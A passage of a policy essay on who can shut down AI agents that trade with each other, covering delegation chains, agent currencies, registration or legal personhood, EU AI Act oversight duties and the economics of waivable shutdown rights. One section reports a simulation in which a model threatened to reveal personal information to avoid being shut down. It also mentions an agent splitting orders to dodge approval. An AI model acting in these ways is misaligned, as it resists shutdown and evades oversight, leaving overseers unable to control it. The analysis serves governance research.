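Delegation between agents makes this worse, because the original instruction constrains each new task less than the one before. The manufacturer might ask for enough seals to keep production going. The buying agent tells a second agent to secure a supply, and the second tells a third to reserve all the stock within 300 kilometres. Each instruction is a fairly natural reading of the last. Miehling and colleagues note that people can't check all these steps at the speed companies want, and that having another agent check them recreates the original problem.

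Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) would build more of the safeguards into the market itself. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they argue that people often can't oversee agents in real time because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. They call a set of markets where agents trade with each other a "sandbox economy". Its permeability is how much events inside it can affect the ordinary economy, and vice versa.

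Giving agents their own currency could make these markets less permeable, with controls and perhaps human oversight where they exchange it for ordinary money. Agents could bid for seals in credits, but a wholesaler would receive no euros until the credits were exchanged. The exchange's operator could therefore halt a buying frenzy without finding every agent involved. This would be a very powerful shutdown right, so it would matter greatly who the operator was.

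It would also be hard to get companies to join. Tomašev and colleagues stress that no single actor controls permeability, which depends on everyone's choices. A pump maker that offered a wholesaler ordinary money would probably get the seals first, so the others would have a reason to leave the scheme too.

Tomašev and colleagues also discuss giving each user's agent the same amount of currency to bid for shared resources, an idea based on Ronald Dworkin's philosophical work on fairness. If the region ran such an auction for scarce seals, a waterworks with a burst pump could outbid a manufacturer that was only building up stock. The waterworks would then have some influence over who got the seals without a right to stop anyone's agent. They accept that more capable agents may still bid better, and that people without agents would need some other protection. It is also unclear whether a large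 city's waterworks and a two-person workshop should get equal budgets.

### Registering agents or making them legal persons

All these rules depend on knowing who is responsible for an agent. Hadfield and Koh point out that governments had to create systems for identifying people. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames on its population, partly to collect taxes. Companies today have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. Agents have no comparable system, and Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to hold agents accountable.

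The law could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that answers for everything it does. The wholesaler would then know whom to call on Friday afternoon. But somebody would have to decide whether to register the agent to the manufacturer or the procurement company, and registration alone wouldn't give either of them the means to stop it. The law could sensibly also bar a company from registering agents that it can't shut down. Helper agents could take the same registration as the agent that started them, while the broker's freight agent would have its own.

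Alternatively, the law could make agents legal persons, as it does corporations. An agent could then sue and be sued in its own name, and would need assets that a court could seize. People harmed by an agent could sue it even when no human was at fault.

The amount of money in the agent's name would strongly affect whether the people who set it up take precautions. Suppose a precaution costs 4 and cuts the chance of a loss of 100 from 10% to 2%, preventing an expected loss of 8. If the agent has assets of only 20, the precaution would save those people just 1.6 on average, so they have little reason to take it. Requiring minimum assets or insurance would reduce this problem.

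Legal personhood also leaves open who could switch the agent off. A company is a legal person too, but its shareholders can wind it up. If an agent's owners kept a similar right, personhood would change who pays for its mistakes but not who controls it. If nobody had that right, the agent would be as hard to shut down as the unchangeable Tornado Cash contracts, and it would also have its own money. Hadfield and Koh don't choose between registration and personhood. Registration seems better for this purpose because it gives a court or a trading partner someone to send a shutdown order to.

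They also raise the possibility of licensing agents for particular kinds of work, such as law, finance or running critical infrastructure, much as governments license doctors. A licence could confine an agent to approved platforms. The licensing body could revoke the licence, so it too would hold a shutdown right. It could take the waterworks into account but would probably act slowly.

### What European law requires

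The EU AI Act already divides human oversight between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. The procurement company could be both if it built its own buying agent.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it misbehaves, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button, or something similar, that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

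Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if it puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds a gap between the two articles. A provider must build in oversight measures or tell deployers which ones to adopt, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to adopt them. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and a court might decide that this includes instructions on oversight, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the duty extends to complex measures. The gap matters because the deployer is closest to what the agent does.

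None of these duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the EU's member states approved in June 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A major reason was delays to the technical standards companies need to comply.

Even then, the duties may not apply to the manufacturer's agent. They cover only high-risk systems, meaning those used in eight areas, such as education and the administration of justice, or as safety components in regulated products. Buying pump parts doesn't obviously qualify. Draft guidelines from the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. An agent sold for any office task might therefore need a stop button by law, while one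 sold only for purchasing might not, even if both were used to buy the same parts.

The Act is weaker still on chains of agents. If the buying agent and the freight agent were both high-risk, each would need a means of interruption and a trained overseer. But Articles 14 and 26 don't require the procurement company to tell the haulage broker that it has stopped its agent, or require the broker to respond. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing many interacting agents takes information that no single company can collect, and suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information regulators already receive.

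Some companies in the chain fall outside the Act's main categories. A firm that runs a certificate-checking tool, for example, may be neither a provider nor a deployer. In that case, the Act relies mostly on the firm's contracts with the companies that use the tool, even though the gaps first arose in contracts.

Regulators can order a company to withdraw a system, and can ask other companies to block the connections through which customers reach it. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but the AI Office takes over when one company makes both the system and its underlying model. A chain that crosses three countries could therefore involve several regulators. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, only some of whom worked on enforcement.

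Gardhouse and colleagues also question whether the traditional tools will work. A kill switch that shuts an agent down after certain events requires someone to specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for an agent working in new situations. A rollback requires a safe earlier state to return the system to. Restoring the procurement company's settings from Thursday also wouldn't fix the pumps that already contain the wrong seals.

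The point about kill switches is stronger for automatic ones than for manual ones, because a person can press stop without having predicted the problem, as long as they notice it in time. This is a reason to use automatic limits for fast and familiar failures and a manual stop for the rest.

### Will the agent accept the order?

Legal rights over an agent are less useful if the agent resists. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a simulation in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal, such as promoting American industry, and access to a company's emails. When Claude learned from the emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information unless they changed their minds. The company and its emails were invented, so the result shows that a model can behave this way but not how often one would in ordinary use.

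Microsoft wants to rule out such behaviour in its own models. In September 2026 it released a 37-page draft code to guide the models it develops from 2027, Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, went out for public consultation. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

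A buying agent that followed this code would leave the seals unbought rather than split the order into pieces small enough to avoid approval. That would be an improvement, but Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft to train any models, so nobody knows how well it works.

A model that accepts shutdown still has to check who is giving the order. During the rush for seals, a rival's agent could pose as the procurement company and tell the buying agent to stop. But if the buying agent demanded too much proof, it might ignore a real emergency. The deployer can avoid some of these problems by stopping the software that runs the agent, since this doesn't require the model's cooperation.

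### Should anyone be able to sell a shutdown right?

Suppose the procurement company offers the manufacturer a discount of 3 a year for giving up its right to shut down the agent. The right is worth 2 a year to the manufacturer and 4 to the waterworks and other outsiders, and uninterrupted service is worth 3.5 to the procurement company. The manufacturer gains 1 from the deal and the procurement company gains 0.5, so they agree to it, even though outsiders lose 4.

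A law could prevent this by barring the holder from selling or waiving the right. The Market Access Rule already does this for brokers' financial limits, and most countries won't enforce a contract in which a worker gives up the right to quit.

Such a law would also have to cover disguised waivers. If the contract charged the manufacturer a penalty of 1,000 for using the switch, the manufacturer would formally keep the right but never use it.

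Hold-up is a good argument against the idea. Suppose the procurement company could spend 10 to prepare its agent for the pump business and earn 12 from doing so over the contract. If the manufacturer can switch the agent off at any time and stop paying, it can threaten to do so unless it gets half of the 12. The procurement company would expect to keep only 6, so it wouldn't spend the 10. A binding promise by the manufacturer not to use the switch would solve this, but the law would forbid such a promise.

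The law could deal with this by separating the right to stop the agent from the right to stop paying. If the manufacturer could shut the agent down but still owed the agreed fee, threatening to do so would gain it nothing. Deals the agent had already made would also stand, so sellers wouldn't have to worry about a shutdown either.

Abuse of a shutdown right is harder to prevent. A government could switch off agents that help its critics, or a director could stop an agent whose logs would reveal a fraud. When people can bargain over the right, they can refuse to deal with a holder they distrust or pay that holder to give it up. If nobody can waive the right, they can only refuse to deal. Some people will reasonably prefer software that nobody can stop, as some users of Tornado Cash did.

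A compulsory switch also gives attackers something to steal. If 500 companies' agents share one master key with a 1% chance of theft each year, and a shutdown costs each company 10, the expected loss is 50 a year. The expected loss is the same if each company has its own key with the same chance of theft, but then about five companies a year lose their agents while the other 495 carry on. With the master key, all 500 stop at once about once a century, and none can cover for the others. Separate keys are therefore much safer, though they make it slower to stop every agent in a real emergency.

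These objections rule out giving everyone who deals with an agent a shutdown switch that can't be waived. They are weaker against a narrower rule that every agent that trades with strangers must have at least one identified party able to stop it. That party could transfer the right to someone equally capable but couldn't abolish it. The manufacturer could then accept its discount, as long as the procurement company kept a working switch.

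This narrower rule would ensure that someone could shut down every agent, but it wouldn't require anyone to do so. The procurement company could keep a working shutdown switch and still leave the agent running because stockpiling seals was profitable.
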